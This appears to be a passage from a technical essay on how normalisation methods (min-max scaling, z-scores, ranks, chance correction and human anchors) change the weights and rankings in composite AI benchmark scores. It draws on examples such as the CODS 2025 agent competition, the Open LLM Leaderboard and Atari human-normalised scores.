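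Some evaluators treat the variance that remains after min-max scaling as useful information. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which rates the quality of 158 AI benchmarks, rescales two of its indicators to a range of 0 to 1 and then gives more weight to the one with the larger standard deviation, on the grounds that it separates the benchmarks better. But that indicator would already have more influence on an equally weighted sum, so the extra weight increases the imbalance.

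### Outliers and skewed scores

Min-max and z-score rescaling disagree most when one criterion has an outlier, a score far from all the others. *Step 4 Normalisation* (Domínguez-Torreiro, 2023), a set of European Commission training slides, gives an example with two measures for 27 European countries. Employment rates range from 64.8% to 82.9%. Long-term unemployment averages 2.15% and ranges from 0.5% to 7.7%, the rate in Greece.

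After min-max scaling, the variance is 0.08 for employment and 0.05 for unemployment. Unemployment has the smaller variance because Greece's rate is so high that the other countries are close together near the good end of the scale. After conversion to z-scores, both variances are 1, but the range is 3.65 for employment and 4.54 for unemployment.

Those last two numbers are simply each measure's range divided by its standard deviation, and they determine how far the two methods diverge. For criteria $i$ and $j$ with the same nominal weights under both methods,

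$$\frac{t_{\text{min-max}}}{t_{z}} = \frac{\text{range}_j/\sigma_j}{\text{range}_i/\sigma_i}$$

where $t$ is the number of points on $j$ that make up for one point on $i$. With equal weights, one point of long-term unemployment is worth 2.5 points of employment under min-max scaling and 3.1 with z-scores. An outlier widens the range more than it raises the standard deviation, so min-max scaling makes each point on that criterion count for less than z-scores do.

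The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), the standard manual for country rankings, warns that min-max scaling can stretch an indicator whose values lie in a small interval and so increase its effect more than z-scores would. This happens with harmlessness in models A to D, where the rates are 7.5 and 7.07, but in the European example unemployment has the smaller range and counts for more with z-scores. Which method gives an indicator more effect depends on the ratio of its range to its standard deviation, not on how small the interval is.

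Z-scores don't remove outliers either. Greece's z-score for unemployment, with the sign reversed so that higher is better, is −3.50. The best z-score is only 1.04 for unemployment and 1.31 for employment, so with equal weights, even the best employment score in the data couldn't offset Greece's unemployment score. Min-max and z-score rescaling are both linear, so they shift and stretch a set of scores without changing its shape. If most models are bunched at one end, with a long tail towards the other, the rescaled scores are just as skewed as the originals.

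Evaluators who want to reduce the influence of extreme scores have to treat them in a separate step. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* suggests treatment if skewness (how lopsided the scores are) is above 2 or below -2 and kurtosis (how heavy their tails are) is above 3.5, or if kurtosis alone is above 10. Long-term unemployment meets the first condition, with a skewness of 2.05 and a kurtosis of 5.02. One treatment is winsorisation, which replaces an outlier with the next most extreme score.

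*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) similarly clips its z-scores to the interval from $-c$ to $c$, then rescales that interval to run from 0 to 1. The paper acknowledges that min-max scaling can exaggerate small differences, particularly in datasets that cover only a few languages.

Winsorising extreme scores seems a poor default for a safety test. An extreme unemployment figure could reflect a temporary shock or a recording error, but if one model answers far more harmful prompts than the others, that may be the most important result in the table, and winsorisation would hide it.

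Taking logarithms is another way to deal with skew. Its advantage for unsafe answers is that a fall from 6% to 3% counts as much as a fall from 2% to 1%, because each halves the number of unsafe answers. The drawbacks are that a percentage point no longer has a fixed value and that a model with no unsafe answers has no score, since zero has no logarithm.

Another option is to replace scores with ranks, which removes outliers but also any information about how far apart the scores are. Models A to D would tie, since each model's ranks on the two criteria add up to five. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) considered standardized ranks for *F-Eval*, a test of basic language abilities, but rejected them because they discard the size of the differences between models. They instead passed the scores through an S-shaped curve, which flattens the extremes. With their settings, a point at either end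 of the reference interval counts about 30% less than a point in the middle, so there is no single exchange rate.

### Whether to rescale at all

The OECD handbook says that rescaling is sometimes unnecessary, as in an index of how prepared businesses are for online trade, where every indicator is the percentage of enterprises that have a given technology. If rescaled, the percentages would lose their meaning. Domínguez-Torreiro recommends rescaling even when the units are the same if the variances differ, so that the most variable criterion does not have undue influence.

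The disagreement is about what a weight means. If the makers chose the weights as exchange rates between raw points, rescaling replaces those rates with ones they did not choose. If they meant the weights as shares of the variance, raw totals usually won't match those shares. Z-scores come closer than min-max scaling, but they usually don't match either when the nominal weights are unequal, because variance depends on squared weights.

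The OECD's reason for leaving percentages unscaled does not apply to a win rate and a harmlessness score, because they don't count the same things. Still, a raw total is easier to check, since readers can work out its exchange rate from the stated weights alone and decide whether it is reasonable. For a rescaled total, they also need each criterion's range or standard deviation, which leaderboards don't always report.

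Raw addition does require every term to be on the scale that the makers had in mind when they set the weights.

### The CODS 2025 agent competition

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition whose organizers combined terms on different scales. The competition tested industrial agents and did not measure safety. The agents all used the language model LLaMA-3-70B and had to retrieve sensor data, diagnose faults and organize repairs for equipment such as chillers.

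In the planning track, teams improved the prompts that produce a plan, and the organizers held fixed the code that carries out the plan. In the execution track, teams improved the code, and the plan was fixed. Of the 149 registered teams, 11 had results in both tracks and entered the final ranking.

The score for a track was

$$C_{\text{track}} = 0.6\,S_{\text{public}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{hidden}} + 0.1\,\tau$$

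$S_{\text{public}}$ is the percentage of 11 scenarios that the agent completed during the open phase, $S_{\text{hidden}}$ is the percentage for 11 new scenarios afterwards, and $\tau$ is a semantic matching score called t-match. The final score gave planning a weight of 0.4 and execution a weight of 0.6. The first four teams and the ninth scored as follows:

| Place | Team | Planning | Execution | Final |
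|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smart Maintenance Crew | 56.528 | 57.318 | 57.002 |
| 2 | WaterLevel | 60.049 | 54.593 | 56.775 |
| 3 | LostSouls | 51.857 | 51.869 | 51.864 |
| 4 | BlueCube | 60.049 | 46.406 | 51.863 |
| 9 | horizon | 32.768 | 57.323 | 47.501 |

The public and hidden scores ran from 0 to 100, but t-match ran from 0 to 1, so despite its nominal weight of 10%, it added at most 0.05 points to any team's score in a track. Going from the worst possible t-match to the best had the same effect on the total as gaining one sixth of a percentage point on the public score, where a single scenario was worth about nine points.

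The error decided the winner. Smart Maintenance Crew beat WaterLevel by 0.227 points, and without t-match the margin would have been 0.230, so the term made almost no difference. If the organizers had multiplied t-match by 100 to match the other terms, WaterLevel would have won by 0.126. The third- and fourth-place teams, which were 0.001 points apart, would also have swapped places. Min-max scaling or z-scores would have removed the mismatch in units automatically, and checking the largest value each term could add would have revealed it. Patel and colleagues say that an audit of the scoring before the competition would have caught it.

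The weights of the two tracks also affected who won. With equal weights, WaterLevel would have won by 0.398 points. It led Smart Maintenance Crew by 3.521 points on planning and trailed by 2.725 on execution, so it would have finished ahead with any execution weight below about 0.56. Patel and colleagues also recalculated the ranking for 80 combinations of track weights and t-match scales, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them. That figure probably exaggerates the instability, because the execution weights ranged from 0 to 1, and no organizer would run two tracks and give one of them no weight.

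Patel and colleagues do not report effective weights, but anyone can calculate them from the final scores of the 11 ranked teams. This calculation, which is not in their paper, gives a variance of 83.9 for planning, 29.0 for execution and a covariance of 4.7. The numerators are

- planning: 0.16 × 83.9 + 0.24 × 4.7 = 14.6
- execution: 0.36 × 29.0 + 0.24 × 4.7 = 11.6

The effective weights are therefore about 56% for planning and 44% for execution, against nominal weights of 40% and 60%. The organizers weighted execution more heavily because they considered it harder and closer to real use, but the differences between the teams came mostly from planning. Two teams with planning scores near 33, horizon and EXL Health, account for 61% of the planning variance.

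Rescaling the two track scores, with the nominal weights unchanged, would have made execution count for more. One execution point was worth 1.5 planning points in the official total. It would have been worth 2.5 with min-max scaling and 2.55 with z-scores. The two methods rank all 11 teams in the same order as each other. Compared with the official ranking, the top three are unchanged, horizon rises from ninth to fifth, and BlueCube falls from fourth to sixth.

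It is less clear that a higher weight for execution would have produced a better ranking. Across 13 entries, the rank correlation between public and hidden execution scores was −0.13, so success in the open phase did not predict success on new scenarios. Smart Maintenance Crew's execution score fell from 72.73 to 45.45 between the two phases. Yet the formula gave the public score twice the weight of the hidden one, and rescaling the track totals would not change that ratio.

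Planning had the larger effective weight even though it could not separate the top entries. Four accounts tied for the highest public planning score, 72.73 (8 of 11 scenarios). Only two belonged to teams in the final ranking, WaterLevel and BlueCube. These two teams also had the same hidden planning score, and their planning totals agree to three decimal places, so execution alone separated second place from fourth. Patel and colleagues conclude that execution decided the top four places. This is true of WaterLevel and BlueCube, but the winner had a lower public planning score, 71.43, and a planning total 3.5 points below WaterLevel's.

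## How the choice of compared models changes the score

Min-max scaling uses the lowest and highest scores among the compared models, and z-scores use the mean and standard deviation of those scores, so a model's normalized score depends on which other models are in the table. Leaderboards keep adding models, and each addition can change the scores and order of the models already there. A rank reversal occurs when two models swap places only because a third joins or leaves the comparison.

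### Adding model E

Model E, the late arrival, scores 55 on helpfulness and 60 on harmlessness. Its helpfulness lies inside the range of the first four models, so that range stays at 30 points. Its harmlessness is 34 points below the previous minimum, so that range grows from 4 points to 38. With min-max scaling and weights of 0.5, the results are as follows:

| Model | Helpfulness, rescaled | Harmlessness, rescaled | Composite with E | Composite without E |
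|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| D | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.08 | |

Model C falls from first to third and B rises from last to second, although the raw scores of A to D have not changed. One harmlessness point was worth 7.5 helpfulness points before E was added and is now worth 30/38, or 0.79. Model A's composite has nearly doubled, so anyone comparing two editions of this leaderboard would think A had improved.

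Z-scores also put A first. Adding E raises the standard deviation of harmlessness from 1.6 to 14.5 points but barely changes that of helpfulness, so the exchange rate drops from 7.07 to 0.74. The composites are 0.97 for A, 0.54 for B, 0.14 for C, −0.29 for D and −1.37 for E.

Adding a safer model than E could also change the winner. Under min-max scaling, any newcomer with a helpfulness score between 50 and 80 and a harmlessness score below 93.5 puts A ahead of C. A's own harmlessness score is 94, so the newcomer could be almost as safe as A.

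Adding a different model can shift the ranking the other way. Suppose model F refuses nearly everything and scores 10 on helpfulness and 100 on harmlessness. If F replaces E in the comparison with A to D, the ranges become 70 points for helpfulness and 6 for harmlessness, so one harmlessness point is worth 11.7 helpfulness points. Model D then ranks first with 0.62, followed by C with 0.61 and B with 0.51, while A and F tie for last with 0.50. An evaluator could therefore make A, C or D the winner by choosing which weak model to include.

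Adding a model changes the min-max scores only if one of its scores falls outside the existing range, so an exact copy of a listed model has no effect. A single extreme score, however, can change the combined scores and the ranking. Z-scores change with almost every added model. For example, adding a model that scores 65 on helpfulness and 94 on harmlessness leaves all four min-max scores unchanged, but under z-scores it lowers the exchange rate to 6.15, which puts A ahead of C.

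### The condition for a reversal

Suppose one model leads another by $g$ points on helpfulness and trails it by $h$ points on harmlessness. At an exchange rate of $t$ helpfulness points per harmlessness point, the more helpful model ranks higher when

$$t < \frac{g}{h}$$

Adding a model reverses the order of a pair if it moves $t$ from one side of the pair's $g/h$ to the other. This ratio is 20/3, or about 6.67, for A and C and for B and D, and it is 5 for B and C. Adding model E lowers $t$ from 7.5 to 0.79, which reverses the order of all three pairs. It also breaks the tie between A and D, whose ratio is exactly 7.5. A and B keep their order, as do C and D, because the ratio for both pairs is 10, which is above both values of $t$.

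With any number of criteria, the order of two models depends on the sign of

$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{b_i}\,\Delta_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between their raw scores on criterion $i$ and $b_i$ is the range or standard deviation. If one model is at least as good as the other on every criterion, no newcomer can put it behind. A newcomer that stretches every $b_i$ by the same factor changes no order either. Reversals require models that are better on different criteria and a newcomer that stretches some scales more than others. Helpfulness and harmlessness often meet the first requirement, because a model that refuses more requests tends to gain on one and lose on the other.

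### The analytic hierarchy process

Decision analysts have argued about rank reversal since the 1980s, mainly over Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process (AHP). In AHP, people compare options two at a time on each criterion, and the analyst turns the comparisons into scores. The original version divides the scores on each criterion by their total so that they add up to 1, then takes a weighted sum. *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* (Belton and Gear, 1983) gave the first example of a reversal, produced by adding a copy of the preferred option.

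A copy isn't necessary, as Schoner (1991), in *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP*, showed with a small example. Option X has 1 unit of value on the first criterion and 3 on the second, and option Y has 3 and 1. Both totals are 4, so with equal weights X and Y tie at 0.5. Then option Z arrives with 2 and 1, which makes it worse than Y on the first criterion and equal on the second. The totals rise to 6 and 5, and the new scores are

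- X: ½ × 1/6 + ½ × 3/5 = 0.383
- Y: ½ × 3/6 + ½ × 1/5 = 0.350
- Z: ½ × 2/6 + ½ × 1/5 = 0.267

X is now ahead of Y, although the ratings of both are unchanged. A unit on the first criterion now counts for less than a unit on the second, and Y's advantage is on the first. The mechanism is the same as with model E, except that the divisor is the total instead of the range.

Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, defend reversals as a natural part of relative measurement. They describe a woman who slightly prefers one of two hats, until the shop assistant finds another copy of the one she prefers. She may then buy the other hat, because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same one. They argue that a method that always preserved the order would be wrong, because more copies can make an option less valuable.

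Schoner replies that if scarcity matters, it should be a criterion of its own. He imagines someone who rates summer activities on enjoyment and exercise and finds tennis better than golf. If this person adds hiking and gives it the same ratings as tennis, golf can come out first, and they spend the summer playing golf even though they would rather play tennis or hike. I find the hat case plausible, but it has little to do with harmlessness, because adding another model to the table doesn't make model A's answers safer or more dangerous.

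Some reversals are reasonable, and Schoner distinguishes them from unjustified ones, which disappear when the new option is removed. Suppose a diner at an unfamiliar restaurant orders steak because he doesn't trust the cook with salmon. When the waiter mentions that frogs' legs are available, the diner concludes that the cook must be skilled and switches to salmon. He wouldn't switch back if the frogs' legs ran out, because he would still expect the salmon to be cooked well.

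By this test, the reversal that E causes is unjustified, since removing E puts C back in first place. E's score does show how badly a model can do on the harmlessness test, which could be a reason to treat the gap between 94 and 98 as small. But an evaluator who accepts that reason should keep the wider scale after E is removed from the leaderboard, whereas min-max scaling over the listed models narrows it again.

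### Fixed sets and growing leaderboards

Relative scores are easier to defend when the set of options is fixed. A buyer who has to choose among models A to D can decide that going from 94 to 98 on harmlessness is worth as much as going from 50 to 80 on helpfulness. Min-max scaling with equal weights then matches the buyer's judgment, and no model will be added later to change the result. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* similarly argues that rank reversal does not invalidate Saaty's method, but that analysts have to identify the situations it suits.

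The defence fails when the set grows and the weights stay the same. To keep the buyer's exchange rate of 7.5 after E arrives, the harmlessness weight would have to rise from 0.5 to 0.905, because each harmlessness point is now divided by 38 instead of 4. Schoner demonstrates such an adjustment with houses of known value. Two houses are worth 30 and 15 units. Location contributes 24 of the 45 units in total, size 15 and condition 6, and the correct weights are these sums divided by 45. A third house, worth 30, changes the sums to 44, 17 and 14, so the weight of location rises from 53% to 59% and that of size falls from 33% to 23%. With the new weights, the first house is still worth twice as much as the second, whereas the old weights would make it appear to be worth only 1.53 times as much.

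Few leaderboard operators could ask for new weights every time they add a model. Schoner gives the similar example of a university admissions committee. If the committee scores applicants relative to one another, applications that arrive on the second day can change the ranking of the first day's applicants, and so affect which of them get in.

Saaty and colleagues describe a version of their method that prevents this. The analyst sets the scale with the first group of options and compares later options with the best of that group, even if the later options score above 1. The same idea works for min-max scaling. If the evaluator keeps the bounds from models A to D, C stays first, and E gets −8.5 on harmlessness and a composite of −4.17. The order of the first four no longer changes, but the exchange rate still depends on which models happened to come first. Anchors avoid that problem because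 they don't come from the compared models.

### Relative scores in AI evaluations

*TML-Bench* acknowledges that its scores depend on the observed range of performance. It compares ten models in twelve settings (four data science competitions, each with three time limits) and applies min-max scaling to each model's median of five runs in each setting. In the competition to predict which bank customers will leave, the best median with the longest time limit is 0.928, several models are close to 0.92, and one model has 0.813. Because of that low result, the range is at least 0.115, so a model with 0.920 gets a rescaled score of at least 0.93. If the lowest score had been 0.920, the same model would have got 0.

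This matters more after the next step in the calculation, which keeps only each model's best rescaled score across the three time limits in each competition. If one model does very badly at one time limit, all the others get high rescaled scores there. Those are likely to be the scores they keep, so the competition hardly separates them. Adding weaker models would not displace the overall winner, MiniMax-M2.1-TEE, because it has the top score in all four competitions, but it could change the order of the models below it.

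Min-max scaling can also affect training data. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trains models to predict which of two research ideas performed better, using 11,488 pairs built from public leaderboards. It applies min-max scaling to each metric over all the entries on a leaderboard and averages the metrics if there are several. About 85% of the leaderboards have a single metric, so rescaling can't change the order of their entries. On the rest, an unrelated entry could in principle change which idea in a pair is labeled the winner.

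### Average ranks and win rates

Replacing scores with ranks seems to solve the problem, because it removes the units and gives every criterion the same spread. If $n$ models have no ties, their ranks on any criterion are the whole numbers from 1 to $n$, which have a variance of $(n^2-1)/12$.

But the distance between two models in ranks is one more than the number of models between them, so it depends on which models are compared. Models A to D tie on average rank, with a rank sum of 5 each. Adding model E, which is very unsafe and ranks last on harmlessness, leaves the others' harmlessness ranks unchanged, but its helpfulness score of 55 puts it below C and slightly above D. D, the most harmless model, falls from fourth to fifth on helpfulness, so its ranks now add up to 6, while A, B and C still have 5. If E had scored 45 on helpfulness, all four would still be tied.

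A mean win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins across all opponents and tests, has the same weakness. A model with rank $r$ among $n$ models on a test beats $n-r$ others, so without ties the mean win rate and the average rank produce the same order.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with nine tasks. Models P, Q and R are there from the start, and S joins later:

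| Number of tasks | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Without S, P and Q have 10 wins each and R has 7. With S included, Q has 19 wins, P has 16, S has 10 and R has 9. (The paper gives P 17, which seems to be a counting error and doesn't affect the order.) Q moves ahead of P because it beats S on all nine tasks, while P beats S on only six. But P still beats Q on six of the nine tasks.

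Zhang and Hardt tested eleven benchmarks that rank models by win rate. Three came from HELM, Stanford's general suite for language models, seven from its counterpart for image generators, and one from a set of coding tests. They first ranked only the top 20% of models, then used a search algorithm to find which of the remaining models would change that ranking most if added. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model moved by half the length of the ranking or more. In one test of image aesthetics, 40% of the pairs of top models changed order.

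These are close to worst cases, because the algorithm looked for the most disruptive additions. The groups were also small. The image benchmarks had 26 models each, so the top 20% is about five models, and half the length of that ranking is two places. The results show that the order of the leading models can depend on weak ones, but not how often ordinary additions change it.

Zhang and Hardt could not run this test on benchmarks that average raw scores, because adding a model to those does not affect the others. The same is true of HELM Safety, which uses a plain mean. For seven such benchmarks, they instead replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which pulls all models' scores on that task closer together and so reduces the task's influence on the average. On OpenLLM, a leaderboard with six tasks, they kept at least half of the correct answers in every task. Even then,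 13% of the pairs among 100 models could change order, and one model could move about 45 places. By comparison, adding model E shrank the rescaled differences in harmlessness among A to D by a factor of 9.5.

In both experiments, benchmarks whose tasks ranked the models more differently tended to be less stable. The correlation between this disagreement in rankings and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96 for averaged scores and 0.61 for win rates. This fits the condition for a reversal, since adding a model can reverse the order of two others only if each is better on a different criterion. The two criteria rank models A to D in opposite orders, which is the highest possible disagreement.

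### When pairwise majorities are consistent

Zhang and Hardt connect the instability of win rates to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It concerns rules that combine several rankings of three or more options into one. If such a rule works for every possible combination of rankings, respects unanimous preferences and does not simply copy one of the rankings, the order of two options must sometimes depend on a third. The theorem covers rules that use only ranks, so it does not apply to adding up raw scores on fixed scales.

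*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looks for another way out by asking whether real benchmarks produce every possible combination of rankings. The researchers first show that the problem is common. On the world history questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, they ranked 15 models by their average rank on accuracy, speed and answer length. Claude 3 Opus came third, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They then added a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all the others but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Llama 2 came last, but Claude fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

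One alternative is pairwise majority, in which one model beats another if it is better on more criteria, so a third model can't affect the result. But the results can form a cycle. In the subject of formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and length. No ranking of the three agrees with all these results. A search over different sets of criteria and models found cycles in 51 subjects.

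Gordienko and colleagues identify three conditions that each rule out cycles, the first two when the number of criteria is odd:

- The models can be placed along a line so that each criterion has one favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side.
- Every group of three or more models can be split in two so that each criterion puts one part entirely above the other, though criteria may differ on which part is better.
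- No two criteria disagree about more than one pair of models.

The experiments tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of criteria on all 57 subjects. Pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The ranking was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency it was consistent in 81% of cases. The 81% figure is more relevant to helpfulness and safety scores, which also measure different things. Most of the sets had only three to five models, and larger sets leave more room for cycles. On OpenML, a collection of machine learning datasets, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking for only 40 of 80 datasets.

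Consistency also doesn't guarantee a sensible result. Adding honesty as a third criterion would break the ties among models A to D and rule out cycles, as long as no two have the same honesty score. But helpfulness and harmlessness cancel out in every pair, so the final ranking would depend only on honesty.

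## Fixing the scale with chance-level and human baselines

Evaluators can keep new models from stretching or shrinking the scale by setting its bounds with anchors, which are reference scores that do not depend on the models being compared. Common anchors are the score of random guessing and the score of a human.

With a lower anchor $L_i$ and an upper anchor $U_i$ for criterion $i$, the rescaled score is

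$$y_i = \frac{x_i - L_i}{U_i - L_i}$$

A model at the lower anchor gets 0 and a model at the upper anchor gets 1. The formula uses no other model's score, so adding a model cannot change the other models' scores or cause a rank reversal.

The simplest anchors are the ends of the scale. *Socio-Foundation* (2026), which tests how well models simulate the behavior of individual people, uses fixed bounds regardless of the models' scores: 0 and 10 for some ratings, and −5 and 5 for others.

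Suppose an evaluator of models A to E sets anchors of 40 and 90 for helpfulness and 90 and 100 for harmlessness. With weights of 0.5, the results are as follows:

| Model | Helpfulness, rescaled | Harmlessness, rescaled | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.30 | −3.00 | −1.35 |

The order is A, then B and C tied, then D, with or without E.

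The distance between a scale's two anchors still sets its weight, as the divisor does in any rescaling. The helpfulness anchors are 50 points apart and the harmlessness anchors are 10 apart, so one harmlessness point counts as much as 5 helpfulness points, and at that rate B and C tie.

Anchors fix this exchange rate but not the effective weight of harmlessness, which is −2 among A to D and 0.94 once E joins.

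### Correcting for guessing

On a multiple-choice test, a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses at random among $m$ options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is $p = k + (1-k)/m$. Solving for $k$ gives

$$k = \frac{p - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

This is the anchored formula with the chance level as the lower anchor and a perfect score as the upper one. It multiplies every difference in accuracy by $m/(m-1)$:

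| Options | Chance level | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.33 |
| 5 | 20% | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.11 |
| Free answer | about 0% | 1 |

If an evaluator averages a two-option test and a ten-option test with equal weights, correcting for chance makes a raw point on the two-option test count 1.8 times as much as a raw point on the ten-option test. The weights on the raw scores become 64% and 36%. A good argument for this is that the range from guessing to a perfect score is 50 raw points on the two-option test and 90 on the ten-option test, so a raw point on the two-option test represents more knowledge.

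The argument assumes that models guess at random when they don't know the answer, and that extra options make a question harder only by making guesses less likely to succeed. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) casts doubt on this. It compares accuracy on the same 981 questions with five options and with ten. Under the random-guessing assumption, the 93.68% accuracy with five options implies that 92.1% of the answers were known, so accuracy with ten should be 92.9%. It was 83.08%. Correcting for chance slightly widens the gap between the two versions, from 10.6 points to 10.9. Lower odds of guessing correctly clearly don't explain the drop, though the extra options may not explain all of it either, because the ten-option version also shuffled the options.

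Test makers can also make guessing so unlikely to succeed that correcting for it hardly matters. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) splits five-option questions into five yes/no questions and gives credit only if the model gets all five right. Guessing yes or no at random would succeed one time in 32. This and similar changes cut the average success rate of guessing from 22.47% to 2.89%.

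### The Open LLM Leaderboard

The best-known use of chance correction was on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face ran for openly available language models. Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's tests in 2024. Its article *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives three reasons: models had reached human level on several tests, some had probably trained on test questions, and some tests contained errors.

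The new version also stopped averaging raw scores. It first rescaled each test so that chance level was 0 and the maximum was 100, and the announcement acknowledged that this could be seen as changing each test's weight. Two of the six tests, competition mathematics (MATH Level 5) and following formatting instructions (IFEval), require free answers, so chance level is 0 and their scores stayed the same. A raw point on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options, now counted a third more than a point on either of them. After rescaling, two versions of Llama 3 scored 4.92 and 19.67 on GPQA, a difference of nearly 15 points that corresponds to 11 points of accuracy.

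MATH Level 5 and MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of knowledge and reasoning, looked hardest by raw averages. After the correction, GPQA replaced MMLU-Pro as one of the two hardest-looking tests, because most models scored close to chance on GPQA.

The method's multiplier depends on the number of answer options, not on how well models do. MATH Level 5 was one of the two hardest tests, and its multiplier was 1. Alina Lozovskaia, one of the maintainers, was therefore not quite right when she said in InfoQ's *Hugging Face Upgrades Open LLM Leaderboard v2 for Enhanced AI Model Comparison* that the method gives more weight to tests on which models perform close to chance.

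According to Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, when a test's subtasks had different numbers of options, the leaderboard corrected each subtask's score for chance and then averaged the results. MuSR, a test of reasoning over long texts, has murder mysteries with two options, object placement with five and team allocation with three. Raw scores of 70%, 40% and 60% become 40, 25 and 40, for an average of 35. A raw point on the murder mysteries counts 1.6 times as much as one on object placement, although the subtasks have equal nominal weights.

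The leaderboard treated every MMLU-Pro question as having ten options. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, a user named ekurtic pointed out that about 17% of the questions have between three and nine. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) explains that some questions have fewer than ten because a language model expanded them from four options to ten, and human experts then removed added options that turned out to be correct answers. The average is 9.47 options per question.

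These figures imply a true chance level between about 10.8% and 11.5%, so the error was small. A model with 50% accuracy got a corrected score of 44.4 instead of about 43.8. The other models' scores were off by similar amounts, so the mistake is very unlikely to have affected the ranking.

ekurtic suggested a fix that could have made the score worse, which was to group the questions by number of options, correct each group and average the groups. Weighting the eight groups equally would have given the 17% of questions with fewer than ten options seven eighths of the total weight. When another user asked about weights, ekurtic preferred to weight all questions equally, which avoids this problem. The maintainers agreed that the correction needed fixing but later closed the discussion for inactivity.

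Two papers use simpler solutions. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) averages the probability of a correct guess over all questions, and *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) keeps only the MMLU-Pro questions that have ten options.

Hugging Face has since retired the leaderboard, as staff member burtenshaw announced in March 2025. It had evaluated about 11,000 models by then, according to Fourrier, whose team worked on it.

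### Human scores in Atari games

Human anchors became common in research on programs that learn to play Atari video games. A program might score 20 points in one game and 20,000 in another, so an average of raw scores would mostly reflect the games with large numbers. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) tried dividing each score by the absolute value of a random player's score. This worked poorly in games such as Freeway, where the random player scores close to zero. Learning programs scored only 10 to 20 points there, but their normalized scores were in the thousands.

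The paper also suggested using the scores of a beginner and an expert as references. The version that caught on, the human-normalized score, uses a random player and a human:

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{\text{program} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Mnih and colleagues published the standard reference values in 2015, using professional game testers for the human baseline. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses those values.

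The gap between the random and human scores sets each game's weight, sometimes with odd results. *Atari-5* (2022) lists these scores for 57 games. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, the random player scores −18.55 and the human −16.4, a difference of 2.15 points. In Ice Hockey the scores are −11.15 and 0.9, a difference of 12.05. One point in Double Dunk therefore counts 5.6 times as much as one in Ice Hockey. A program that draws at Double Dunk, with a score of 0, reaches 863% of human performance.

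The human testers were also far from the best players. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports that the world records in 58 games have a median human-normalized score of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%. Rainbow, a learning program, had a median of 200% and a mean of 800%. The paper proposes the world records as upper anchors, which makes claims of superhuman play harder to justify. Using them would also change the games' relative weights, because the records exceed the testers' scores by much larger factors in some games than in others.

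A human baseline applies only to the test that the humans took. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) altered some Atari games but kept the human scores from the original games, assuming that the changes made little difference to human players. The paper concedes that the correct way to get a baseline would be to test people on the altered games.

### Human anchors for language models

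*Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) applies the idea to language models that solve mathematical modeling problems. On each of its 18 tasks, a score of 100% means matching a paper that won a top award. For a dragon-dance problem, the winning paper reported a speed of 1.41 meters per second, which is impossible because part of the dragon would move too fast, so the benchmark uses 1.25 as the anchor instead. With the original value, a perfect solution would have scored below 100%.

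*Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests how well models learn unfamiliar games, labels each upper reference as exact, partial or estimated. These labels are useful because an estimated maximum may be too low, which would give points in that game too much weight.

Models can also outperform people. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an accuracy of 67% for Beam, an open-weight language model, on LongBench-v2, a test of understanding long texts, compared with 50.1% for human experts. A scale that sets the human score to 1 would put Beam well above 1. Human performance is still a meaningful reference point on such a test, but developers can no longer use it to judge how much room for improvement is left.

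### Reference models that change during development

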